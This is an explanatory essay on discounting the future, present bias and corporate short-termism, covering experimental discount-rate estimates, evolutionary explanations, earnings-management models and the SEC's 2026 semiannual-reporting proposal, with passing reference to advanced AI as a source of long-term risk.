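# Short-termism and discounting of the future in the development of transformative technology

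## What does it mean to discount the future?

Discounting the future means giving an outcome less weight in a decision the later it comes. People do it when they put off a visit to the dentist, and governments do it with a formula when they weigh the costs of a public project against its benefits. It has the largest effect when a benefit comes early and a bigger cost comes later.

Suppose a town council can license a chemical plant that would bring the town 100 million dollars this year, but whose waste would reach the groundwater in fifty years and do 1 billion dollars of damage. If the council gives both sums the same weight, it refuses the licence. If it discounts the future at 3 percent a year, it counts the damage as about 228 million dollars and still refuses. At 7 percent, it counts the damage as about 34 million and grants the licence. With the same benefit and damage, the decision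 changes at a discount rate of about 4.7 percent.

Societies face the same kind of choice on a far larger scale when they adopt a transformative technology, one that changes society about as much as farming or industry did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be the next such technology. In the worst case, the delayed harm would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

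### How strongly a discount rate acts

The discount rate is the rate at which an outcome's weight falls with each year of delay. The discount factor is the weight left after a given delay. At a constant rate r, each year of delay divides the weight by 1+r, so the factor after t years is 1/(1+r)^t.

| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 50 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
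| 1 percent | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3 percent | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 7 percent | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

At a discount rate of 1 percent, the weight given to a future outcome halves about every 70 years, at 3 percent every 23 and at 7 percent every 10. Choosing 1 percent instead of 7 percent increases the weight of an outcome a decade away by a factor of less than two, but that of an outcome a century away by a factor of more than 300. The choice of rate can therefore largely determine how we assess a harm a hundred years away, even if it has little effect on how we assess a ten-year investment.

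### Reasons for giving later outcomes less weight

A discount rate can stand for several different things. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" to cover any reason for caring less about a later consequence, and "time preference" more narrowly for preferring to have utility (roughly, wellbeing) now rather than later. Pure time preference, usually written ρ, is this narrower preference, which gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later.

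Much discounting reflects the risk that a future reward never arrives, and requires no preference for having things sooner. If a promised payment has a 2 percent chance of falling through each year, the chance that it still arrives after ten years is about 0.82. A discount rate of 2 percent a year gives the payment about the same weight. The same arithmetic applies to the risk that the person waiting dies first. John Rae, the Scottish economist who began the study of discounting in 1834, thought this risk explained why people in safe trades and healthy countries saved more, and why sailors and soldiers were spendthrifts.

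Someone who expects to be richer later has another reason to prefer money now, since an extra 100 dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Inflation also makes later money worth less. A saver who can earn 5 percent at a bank would take 100 dollars today over 103 next year even if she cared equally about both years, because the 100 dollars would grow to 105.

A discount rate for money and a discount rate for wellbeing are different quantities, and their values can differ widely. Economists commonly write the social discount rate, the rate that a society applies to future consumption, as pure time preference plus a term for expected growth. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* traces this formula to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928. A government could use a rate of several percent for money and still hold that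 a person's suffering in 2126 matters exactly as much as the same suffering today. Frederick and colleagues even think it possible that uncertainty, inflation, expected wealth and similar factors explain all the impatience in some experiments, with no pure time preference.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The table above rests on exponential discounting, which means discounting at one constant rate. The economist Paul Samuelson gave it its standard form in 1937. In his model a person values a plan of consumption by adding up the utility of each period after discounting it:

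U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1+ρ) + u(c₂)/(1+ρ)² + …

Here c₀ is consumption now, c₁ is consumption one period later, and u converts consumption into utility. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, and he denied that the result had anything to do with welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Nobody had tested it, so Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula.

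Psychologists who did test how people and animals choose found that a different curve fitted better. In hyperbolic discounting the rate is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones. George Ainslie proposed one version in 1975, in which weight is simply one divided by the delay. The version that Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur put forward in the 1980s is now the usual one:

V = A/(1+kD)

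V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D, and k sets the steepness of the discount curve. The discount rate at delay D is k/(1+kD). With k at 0.25 a month, the monthly rate starts at 25 percent and falls to about 6 percent after a year.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that such a curve can arise without any psychological quirk, when a person discounts only for the risk of losing the reward and does not know how large that risk is. If someone thinks a reward is equally likely to face a 10 percent annual risk of loss or no risk at all, its expected value falls by 5 percent over the first year. By the fiftieth year, a reward that faced the risk would almost certainly be gone, so nearly all the remaining expected value comes from the possibility that there was no risk, and waiting another year barely reduces it.

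Economists found the hyperbola awkward to work with, so most of them use a simplification. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took a form that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to model altruism between generations and applied it to one person's conflicting preferences over time. In this quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, form, the weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight on every future period by the same proportion, which economists call present bias. With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99, the values Laibson used to draw his curve, the weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, a drop of about 40% after the first period and 1% after each later one.

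Hyperbolic discounting is often more short-sighted than exponential discounting over a few weeks, but it can be less so over a century. A hyperbolic curve that starts at 3 percent a year gives outcomes a hundred years away a weight of 0.25, five times the weight under an exponential curve with the same starting rate. Laibson's values, with years as the periods, give a weight of 0.22.

### Preference reversal and time inconsistency

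The shape of the curve also matters because it can make a person's preference reverse as the payments get closer. For example, a person with k at 0.25 a month who can have 100 dollars now or 120 dollars in a month will take the 100, because the later sum is worth 120/1.25, or 96, to her now. If both payments are pushed back by a year, she prefers to wait, because the 100 dollars are worth 100/4, or 25, and the 120 dollars are worth 120/4.25, or 28.2. If she keeps the same curve as the year passes, she will prefer the 120 for eleven months, be indifferent one month before the earlier payment, when each option is worth 80, and after that prefer the 100.

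This is a preference reversal, which an exponential discounter never has. Discounting at a steady 25 percent a month, she also values the later sum at 96 and takes the 100. A year earlier, she values the 100 at 6.9 and the later sum at 6.6. She still prefers the 100 because the added delay shrinks both values in the same proportion.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, was the first to set out the general problem. He asked whether a person who has chosen the best spending plan for the years ahead will keep to it if she is free to reconsider and everything turns out as she expected. She usually will not, unless her discount function is exponential, meaning it has the form k^t, where k is a constant factor. Strotz called this exception the harmony case. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 is comparing two future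 years, but when she reconsiders in 1957, one of those years is the present. Unless her discount rate is constant, the relative weight she gives the two years will have changed, and her plan will change with it.

People can end up abandoning their plans when the weight they give a future day depends on its distance from the present rather than its date. Strotz's example is the champagne he will drink next September 26. If he values it highly because that day is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if the weight depends on how far off the day is, it rises. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone who discounts at one constant rate this year and a different constant rate next year will also abandon plans.

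Time inconsistency is making a plan and later wanting to depart from it without having learned anything new. According to Strotz, a person who foresees this can either bind herself in advance, like Odysseus at the mast, or settle for a plan that her later self will actually follow. Ainslie describes a basic mistrust that people have of their future selves, which would make no sense if their motives stayed consistent. In Laibson's everyday example, he wants this year to start an aggressive savings plan next year, but when next year comes he wants to put it off for another year. A government with preferences of this kind could, in good faith, schedule a costly safety rule to take effect in five years and then postpone it in the fifth year.

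### Why short-termism does not prove impatience

Short-termism is conduct that sacrifices larger later benefits for smaller near ones, whatever its cause. Such conduct is weak evidence of a person's discount rate, because different causes can lead to the same choice. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, a person should wait as long as the reward grows faster than she discounts it. An owner who fells a young forest may therefore discount the future steeply, or may expect the trees to grow slowly.

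The council that licensed the plant may have done so because of its preferences, its beliefs or its incentives. Its preferences were the cause if it knew about the damage but gave it little weight because it was fifty years off. Its beliefs were the cause if it cared a great deal about the town in fifty years but thought the groundwater was safe. Its incentives were the cause if it knew and cared, but signed because the next election was a year away and the plant would bring jobs before then.

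Beliefs are easy to mistake for preferences because both can lead to the same decision. A council that is certain a harm will happen in a century but gives it a weight of 0.05 makes the same decision as one that gives the harm full weight but thinks it has a 5 percent chance of happening. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show that even a person with no pure time preference can appear to discount the future. She has to guess how good or bad a future event will be, and her guesses are right on average but noisier for more distant events. She therefore adjusts each guess towards the average for events of that kind, and adjusts noisier guesses more. If the variance of the noise rises in proportion to the delay t, the weight she gives her guess is 1/(1+αt), where α is the ratio of the noise variance added per period to the real variance among such events. This is the same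 hyperbola as Mazur's.

Ordinary discounting only shrinks a distant harm, but this model can make it look like a benefit. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, α is 0.1 and events of the relevant kind are worth +1 on average. An event that will in fact be worth −1 then looks, on average, neutral from ten periods away and like a gain of 0.5 from thirty.

This person also reverses her choices, because she sees the event more clearly as it approaches. But she has learned something, so she is not inconsistent in Strotz's sense and would see no point in binding herself in advance. A short-sighted choice is therefore not enough to show a short-sighted preference. Real people may still be impatient, and Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight to operate alongside genuine impatience and present bias. Their result also depends on the assumption that distant events are harder to picture than near ones,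 which seems right for most things.

People can also be wrong about themselves. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose patience varies at random and who may overestimate their chances of being patient later. Their preferences are time-consistent, yet in the limit they match the borrowers economists usually describe as present-biased and unaware of it. Shoppers who buy a cheap appliance that wastes electricity also seem to discount the future at rates far above market interest rates. But Frederick and colleagues observe that they may not know how much the better model would save, or may not believe the label.

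Incentives can lead even a patient, well-informed person to make the same choice. Suppose the plant's owner decides whether to build, collects the whole 100 million, and will have to pay for a twentieth of the damage. Even at a discount rate of zero, his share of the harm is 50 million, so he builds. The other 950 million is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Rivalry can have a similar effect. If the next town would license the plant anyway, and the two towns draw on the same groundwater, a council that refuses gives up the 100 million and still suffers the damage.

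A good geological survey would change the mind of a council that had misjudged the groundwater. It would not change the mind of the owner, who may have commissioned it, and a council that discounts the future at 7 percent would still sign after reading it.

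## Why do people prefer sooner rewards?

Most of the evidence on individual impatience comes from experiments with money. A researcher offers a participant 100 dollars today or a larger sum in a year, and raises the larger sum until the participant is willing to wait. Someone who turns down 130 dollars but accepts 135 has a discount rate between 30 and 35 percent a year. In another version, called matching, the participant names the later sum that would be as good as 100 dollars today, which gives a single rate instead of a range.

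Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, gathered 927 estimates from 56 studies of this kind. The delays ranged from a week to 50 years and averaged about four years. The mean discount rate was 80 percent a year and the median was 37 percent, with estimates ranging from −40 to 1,370 percent.

The mean discount rate is probably too high. A researcher who gets a negative rate from a small, noisy experiment will suspect a mistake and may leave it out, while an equally mistaken rate of 200 percent only looks high and gets published. If this happens often, the least precise estimates will also tend to be the largest, and Matousek and colleagues found that they were. Their preferred correction lowers the mean to 33 percent, though the other methods they tried gave results from 15 to 63 percent. They also acknowledge that selective reporting may not fully explain the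 pattern. For example, many experiments never offer a later sum smaller than the immediate one, so they cannot record a negative rate.

The rate also depends on what people are waiting for. With other differences between the studies held constant, it was about 35 percentage points higher for health than for money, and 44 points higher for a mixed group of rewards that included holidays and kisses from movie stars. The rate did not differ systematically between real rewards and ones people were only asked to imagine.

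For losses the rate was about 15 points lower, and one likely reason is dread. In a model by Tannira and Bettencourt, a person discounts at 5 percent a year, but each year of waiting for a loss also brings dread as bad as 2.5 percent of the loss itself. The loss therefore never seems less than half as bad as it would today, however far off it is. If each year's dread were worse than 5 percent of the loss, she would prefer to take the loss at once. The delayed harms of a technology are losses, so experiments with gains may overstate how steeply people discount them, although people can only dread harms they have in mind.

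### Present bias in money and in effort

A high discount rate differs from present bias. To separate the two, Andreoni and Sprenger, in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, had people divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, with interest on whatever they left for later. By varying the dates and the interest rate, a researcher can estimate how steeply someone discounts, how much less she values each extra dollar as she gets more, and her present bias, measured by β, which is 1 if she has none and lower if she has some.

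*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. The average was about 0.95. For money it was 0.98, which was not distinguishable from 1. For dividing up tedious work it was 0.88, or between 0.90 and 0.93 after a correction for selective reporting. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) drew on 86 studies and found a larger gap, with a β of 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards.

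The difference makes sense, because people need not spend money on the day they receive it, whereas they feel the tedium of a task while they are doing it. The "present" may also be very short. Many experimenters delay even the earliest payment a little, so that it is no easier to collect than the later one. *How Soon is Now?*, a laboratory study of 494 people in Kenya, raises the possibility that this delay hides present bias. Imai and colleagues did find more present bias when participants got the money before the session ended than when they got it later the same day.

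Present bias has little direct effect on how much weight people give distant outcomes. Over fifty years, a β of 0.75 is equivalent to adding about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly discount rate. It affects long-term problems more through repetition, when a person or government postpones the same burdensome step every year.

### Is impatience a fixed trait?

Psychologists long treated patience as a trait that appears early in life and lasts. *Delay of Gratification in Children* (Mischel, Shoda and Rodriguez, 1989) describes the best-known test. A four-year-old could have one marshmallow or similar treat at once, or two if she waited about 15 minutes. The children who had waited longer tended to do better at school as teenagers, but the follow-up results came from only a few dozen children, all from the nursery school at Stanford University.

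*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) repeated the analysis with 918 children from a much wider range of families, concentrating on the 552 whose mothers had not finished college. Each extra minute a child waited at age four was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age fifteen. This correlation was half the size of the original, and it shrank by a further two-thirds after controlling for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Most of the difference in achievement was between children who could wait 20 seconds and those who could not.

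The marshmallow test is also a poor measure of time preference. If a four-year-old's choice of one marshmallow now over two in 15 minutes reflected only her discount rate, that rate would be more than 100 percent per 15 minutes, which nobody would apply to her other decisions. She may take the one marshmallow because she is hungry or doubts that the adult will come back.

Circumstances seem to matter among adults too. In *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) offered 13,629 people in 61 countries choices in their local currency. They looked for present bias and four other departures from constant discounting, including the tendency to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and found them consistently across the countries. People on lower incomes did not differ significantly from others in these patterns, but differences between countries were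 associated with economic inequality and broader financial conditions. These findings are a reason for caution about the much higher discount rates that Matousek and colleagues report for Africa, which also come from only two studies.

### Why experimental rates exceed those in economic models

Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Paradox of Doom* that models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of about 5 percent a year. At that rate, an outcome ten years away keeps 61 percent of its weight, compared with 6 percent at a rate of 33 percent.

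Part of the explanation is that experiments with money seem to measure how much people care about their later wellbeing, but do so only indirectly. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson, Laibson and colleagues, 2020) separates choices about "money earlier or later" from choices about consumption or effort on particular dates. A money experiment directly measures the return a person requires before she will accept a later payment. To infer how much she cares about her later wellbeing, a researcher must make assumptions about what else she could do with the money, when she will spend it and how much good it will do her.

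A woman who owes money on a credit card at 20 percent interest should take 100 dollars today over 115 next year, however patient she is, because paying off 100 dollars of debt now saves her 120 dollars next year. A very impatient man who can borrow freely at 5 percent should choose the 115 dollars and borrow against it, which lets him spend more than 100 today. If everyone could borrow and lend freely at one rate, and understood this, the experiments would measure only that rate. Matousek and colleagues suspect that limited access to credit lies behind some of the highest estimates, including those for students. It may also help to explain the figures for health, since nobody can borrow against next year's health.

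Researchers have also often assumed that a second 100 dollars is worth as much to a person as the first. Suppose instead that a person's wellbeing rises with the square root of the money she spends, and that she spends each payment when it arrives and has no other money. If she is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 133 dollars in a year, the later payment gives her only 15 percent more wellbeing, so her annual discount rate for wellbeing is 15 percent rather than the 33 percent that the standard calculation gives.

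The sums in these experiments are often small, so minor inconveniences have a large effect on the results. If collecting a payment next year is five dollars' worth of trouble, that adds about 10 percentage points to the apparent discount rate on a 50-dollar prize and 0.1 points on a 5,000-dollar one. Matousek and colleagues found lower rates where the stakes were higher, and they suggest this kind of inconvenience as a possible reason.

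The 5 percent figure is also biased, because economists choose it to fit interest rates and the amount of capital an economy builds up, and people who save influence both far more than people who spend everything they earn. A population could therefore contain many very impatient people and still have low interest rates. Neither this figure nor the experimental one can represent how much an ordinary person cares about the future. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that the experimental figure also predicts behaviour outside the laboratory poorly.

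### Evolutionary explanations

Pigeons, rats and monkeys also tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, even when waiting would get them more food overall. Interest rates and credit can't explain this preference in animals, so biologists have looked for an explanation in natural selection.

The simplest explanation is that an animal that puts off reproducing may die first, so selection favours earlier reproduction unless waiting brings enough extra offspring to make up for the risk. Population growth also favours reproducing early. If a population grows by 2 percent a year, an offspring born next year will be a 2 percent smaller share of it than one born now. In the basic theory, the discount rate that evolution favours is therefore the death rate plus the rate of population growth.

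For humans, population growth and mortality predict only a small discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt work through an example with realistic birth and death rates, in which the population grows by about 1.8 percent a year and a 25-year-old has roughly a 0.5 percent chance of dying within the year. Added together, these give a discount rate of 2.3 percent, about a fourteenth of the experimental average. In the same example, fertility peaks at age 27.2, and discounting shifts the age at which extra fertility is most valuable to 26.4. They report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in humans and animals.

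Uncertainty about the risk of losing a reward can explain why the discount curve flattens, as in the earlier example of a reward that may or may not be at risk. Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, derived the curve for an animal that does not know the hazard rate. The derivation assumes that the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so low rates are more likely than high ones. Averaged over these rates, the chance that the reward survives a delay t is 1/(1+kt), the same hyperbola that psychologists fit to their data.

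With a mean hazard of 10 percent a year, the reward has a weight of 0.50 after ten years and 0.17 after fifty. If the animal knew that the hazard was exactly 10 percent, the weights would be 0.37 and 0.007. The hyperbola's initial discount rate still equals the mean hazard, so it would be 2 percent if the mean were 2 percent. Sozou's argument explains why impatience falls with delay, but it doesn't explain the initial level of impatience.

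Another possibility is that evolution responds more strongly to risks shared by a whole family line than to risks each member faces separately. For example, an animal might leave four surviving young in a good season and one in a bad season, with good and bad equally likely. If each animal's luck is independent, a large family line grows 2.5-fold in each generation, or about 9,500-fold over ten generations. If all the animals share the same luck, ten generations will typically include five good ones and five bad, and the line grows only 1,024-fold. Each animal faces the same odds in both cases, but the line typically grows more slowly when luck is shared because a bad season affects every member at once.

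Waiting exposes a family line to whatever happens in the meantime, which does more harm when the risks are shared. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) showed that when uncertainty about survival is shared, evolution favours a discount rate higher than the death rate and population growth rate combined. How much higher depends on how much death rates varied in the distant past, which is hard to know. Extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk because it leaves no descendants to make up the loss.

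Kinship is another reason for impatience, and it directly affects how much people care about future generations. Growiec and Prettner note that a child carries only half of each parent's genes. If people valued each generation half as much as the one before, and generations were 25 years apart, they would discount at about 2.8 percent a year. This is again far below the rates found in experiments, though not far from those in economic models.

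Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that most of the impatience people and animals show over short delays must come from something other than death. They argue that much of it reflects what happens to rewards during the wait. An animal that waits for one meal loses time it could have spent finding others, and food can spoil. For people, unpredictable growth is an important factor. In their model, a reward whose value fluctuates loses ησ²/2 from its effective growth rate, where σ is its yearly volatility and η measures the person's aversion to risk. With σ at 0.3 and η at 2, the loss is 9 percentage points a year, and an observer who ignored it would overestimate the person's impatience by that amount.

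The effect is stronger near subsistence. If a person needs a minimum income to live on, her aversion to risks proportional to her income rises steeply as she approaches that minimum. At twice the minimum, she is twice as averse as a rich person with the same tastes, and at 10 percent above it, eleven times as averse. She may look extremely impatient in an experiment when she cannot afford to wait. Better wages, insurance or access to credit would then change her choices without changing her preferences.

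This account is more a list of possible causes than a tested explanation. Tannira and Bettencourt do not measure how much each factor contributes, and they call for experiments that vary the growth of rewards separately from the risk of losing them. Their model also covers only one decision-maker at a time, leaves out how shared risks affect the evolution of preferences, and does not derive the sudden drop in value after the present moment, which β describes.

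### Lives saved now and lives saved later

In all these experiments the person who waits is also the person who benefits. A harm fifty or a hundred years away will fall mostly on other people, so a better test is to ask about those people directly. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked people in about 3,000 households to choose between a government programme that would save some number of lives now and one that would save more lives in the future at the same cost. For the median respondent, saving one life today was as good as saving 6 in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply discount rates of about 7.4 percent a year over 25 years and 3.9 percent over a century.

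Many respondents who preferred the programme that saves lives now explained that society would probably find other ways to save the future lives. Their choice rested on this belief about technology, so it isn't evidence that later people matter less to them. This makes it misleading to read the answers literally, as meaning that most people would let dozens of their descendants die to save one person now.

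In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick tested how far the result depended on the question by giving different versions of a survey to about 400 people. Choices between programmes again suggested steep discounting. But when he asked people directly to compare one death from pollution next year with one death from pollution in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad. Frederick concluded that different questions bring different considerations to mind, such as uncertainty or fairness, and that the implied discount rate can change dramatically as a result.

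Neither kind of question settles what people really want. A direct comparison may invite the answer that sounds fairest, and respondents give up nothing by choosing it. A choice between programmes forces a trade-off, but it reflects both how much people value future lives and what they guess about the future. Still, Frederick's result shows that the ratio of 45 to 1 can't be taken as a measure of how little people care about later generations.

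Experiments with money over months or a few years are an even weaker basis for that conclusion. At a constant discount rate of 33 percent a year, one life today would be worth about 2.4 trillion lives a century from now, which is hundreds of times the number of people alive. Even the programme choices imply a far smaller ratio. A hyperbolic discount curve that starts at the same rate gives a ratio of 34 to 1. That is close to the figure from the household survey, but the match is probably an accident, because the 33 percent rate comes from people's wish to have cash soon and the survey figure comes partly from their hopes for medicine and cleaner industry.

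The money experiments are more useful for predicting whether people will bear a cost themselves. Someone who takes 100 dollars today over 130 next year may well resist a tax that protects people in fifty years, even if she thinks their deaths would be as bad as her neighbours'. She may resist because she is in debt or on a tight budget, in which case we can infer very little about how much those people matter to her.

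## Why do companies and governments act on short horizons?

Investors judge managers on this year's profits, and voters judge ministers on the last few years. Both see only part of the work they are judging. Managers and ministers who want to keep their jobs may therefore make short-sighted decisions, even if they care a great deal about what happens later.

### Why managers inflate earnings when nobody is fooled

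Many economists used to doubt that the stock market could make managers short-sighted. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so if a manager gives up a good investment to make this year look better, investors should pay less for the shares. Michael Jensen, one of these economists, concluded that managers who care about the share price have good reason to think long term.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that an efficient stock market does not stop managers from favoring the short term when investors cannot see everything they do. In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over the years, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total, and they raise their forecasts after a good year. The manager can increase this year's earnings by giving up some of next year's, for example by spending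 less on customer service, or by charging more now and losing customers later. Each extra dollar she brings forward costs more than the last, because she gives up the least profitable investments first.

She cares about the share price because she will soon sell some of her shares. (A possible takeover, or a need to issue new shares, would have the same effect.) Let π be the fraction of her shares she sells each year, r the discount rate, and α the weight investors put on the latest year's earnings in their forecasts. She brings earnings forward until the last dollar costs the company this much next year:

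c′ = (1+r)/(1−π) × (1 + πα/r)

If she sells nothing, the cost is 1+r, and she gives up no investment that returns more than r, as the owners would want. Suppose instead that she sells 5 percent of her shares each year, r is 10 percent and α is 0.2. An extra dollar of earnings this year leads investors to expect another 20 cents in every later year, which is worth 2 dollars today. She gains 10 cents of that through the shares she sells, and she bears next year's loss only on the 95 percent she keeps. Bringing a dollar forward is therefore worthwhile to her until it costs about 1.27 dollars next year, so she turns down any hidden investment that returns less than about 27 percent.

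Investors know what the manager gains by inflating earnings, so they subtract the amount they expect her to have added and value the company correctly on average. She still has reason to keep inflating them, because investors would subtract the same amount from honest figures and undervalue the company. If investors trusted the figures, she would also gain by inflating them. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. A company that brings forward 10 million dollars of earnings every year, at a cost of 12 million the next, reports 2 million less each year from the second year on than if it had never started.

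In this model, the manager's short-termism comes from her incentives and from what investors cannot see, not from unusual impatience. She discounts the future at the same rate as the investors do.

The model also weakens some evidence that seemed to show the stock market does not cause short-termism. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and Jensen inferred that managers have no reason to hold back. But if managers approve only projects that return at least 27 percent, an approval is very good news for shareholders. The more good projects managers turn down, the more the share price should rise when they accept one. Stein admits that the model is hard to test, because managers sacrifice the investments that are hardest to see in a company's accounts.

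### What managers say and what they do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 American financial executives on how they deal with pressure to meet short-term profit targets. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, reports that around 90 percent of them felt this pressure. Almost half said they would rather turn down a project that adds value to the company than miss the profit that stock-market analysts had forecast. However, executives answering a survey may blame outside pressure for choices they would have made anyway.

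Terry looked for the same behaviour in company accounts. Among 4,703 American public companies between 2003 and 2018, profits were at or just above analysts' forecasts much more often than just below them. Companies that just met their forecasts had increased their research and development (R&D) spending by 4.4 percentage points less than companies that just missed, and their growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 points lower.

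Companies are tempted to cut R&D because American accounting rules make them subtract it from profits at once, whereas they spread the cost of a factory over many years. Growth in spending on buildings and equipment did not differ clearly between companies that just met their profit target and those that just missed it. Top executives also had personal reasons to care about the target. Those who just met it earned 3.6 percent more than those who just missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, compared with an average departure rate of 12.3 percent.

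Terry points out that this evidence doesn't prove the targets caused the cuts. Healthier companies can more easily make a last-minute cut, so more of them may end up just above the forecast. But it is hard to explain why so many profits land just above forecasts unless managers are acting to put them there.

### The dispute over the damage

Terry argues that boards accept short-term profit targets, even if these lead managers to cut useful research, because managers enjoy running large research departments and would otherwise spend too much on them. In his model, the targets make the average company about 1 percent more valuable. But research also benefits other companies and their customers, and the owners do not count those benefits. He estimates that the targets slow American economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lower people's welfare by about 1 percent. After a century,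 the slower growth would leave the economy about 5 percent smaller. An earlier draft, Terry (2017), put the loss of growth at 0.1 points a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on how he builds the model.

Stein and Terry therefore disagree about who loses. Stein's managers harm their own shareholders. Terry's shareholders come out ahead, and everyone else pays.

Other researchers doubt that short-termism does much damage. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Kaplan (2018) notes that for at least 40 years, critics have accused American companies of sacrificing their future. He argues that if the critics were right, profits should have fallen by now, but they have not. In an article for Chicago Booth, where he teaches, Kaplan describes an influential criticism from the early 1980s, when Robert Hayes and William Abernathy accused companies of serving existing markets instead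 of creating new ones. He cannot see how companies could have raised their profits for 30 years while neglecting the long term.

The law professor Mark Roe has looked for damage from short-termism in figures for the whole economy. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism*, Roe (2021) accepts critics' frequent point that since the late 1970s American companies have invested less in equipment and other physical assets and spent more on buying back their own shares. But in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* he notes that American companies had a lot of idle capacity after the recession of 2008–2009, and that capital spending fell in a similar way across the developed world. Pressure from American investors is a poor explanation for such a widespread fall. R&D spending, which short-termism should reduce most, has grown faster than the economy, according to Roe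 (2022) in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact*. He allows that some companies may suffer from short-termism even if the economy as a whole does not.

This is good evidence against the claim that short-termism is ruining American business, but it does little to contradict Terry's estimate. A loss of 0.05 percentage points a year would be undetectable in growth figures that vary by whole points from year to year. High profits are also consistent with his model, in which the pressure makes companies more valuable. And R&D can grow faster than the economy but still more slowly than it should, and Roe acknowledges that the real question is whether it is rising fast enough. So the harm is probably modest, and most of it may fall on people outside the companies.

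### Would less frequent reports help?

American public companies have had to report their results every quarter since 1970. On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, proposed to let them file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. Companies that did not opt in would continue to report quarterly (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026).

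The SEC has not adopted the rule. Its page *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) still listed it as a proposal at the end of July, and *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, did the same in late November. The firm expects final rules from the SEC's current programme in early 2027.

MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of August 8, according to a count by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University. The letters are not evidence of how the plan would affect investment.

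The Council of Institutional Investors argues in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that the change would make investors more short-sighted. It expects that, with fewer reports, investors would spend more effort guessing how a company is doing and pay more attention to short-term movements in its share price. A group of Wharton professors also thinks the SEC has overstated the change's benefits and understated its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

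Stein's model leaves open whether reporting every six months instead of every three would reduce short-termism. Managers would have fewer targets to hit, but each report would reflect more real change and less luck, so investors would give it more weight. In the model, that gives managers more to gain from inflating each report.

### Patient investors and harm to others

Technology companies are now spending heavily on artificial intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors care only about the next quarter. *AI executives are thinking in centuries* (Hoffman, 2026) describes investments that will take years to pay off, if they ever do. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was selling a 100-year bond. In the previous quarter, it had spent 16 percent of its profits on share buybacks, the lowest proportion in eight years.

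Some of this evidence of patience is weaker than it looks. The buyer of a hundred-year bond receives interest every year and can sell the bond at any time. About 95 percent of the bond's value comes from the first fifty years of interest if the interest rate is 6 percent. Shareholders don't need to be patient either. If other investors expect an AI project to pay off in 2035, the share price can rise today, and a shareholder who wants her money next month can sell at a profit. Hoffman adds that technology bosses had so far grown richer from their boldest bets, but that investors were already becoming less forgiving of Oracle.

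Data centres are also the kind of investment that short-term pressure should affect least. Everyone can see them, and Stein expects managers to cut spending on plant and equipment last. Terry's results are consistent with this. A company under pressure would sooner cut work that lowers this year's profit and that outsiders cannot easily judge, such as much of the testing of AI systems for dangers. The AI boom therefore shows that the stock market will finance very large projects whose profits are years away, but not that technology companies are free of the pressure Stein described.

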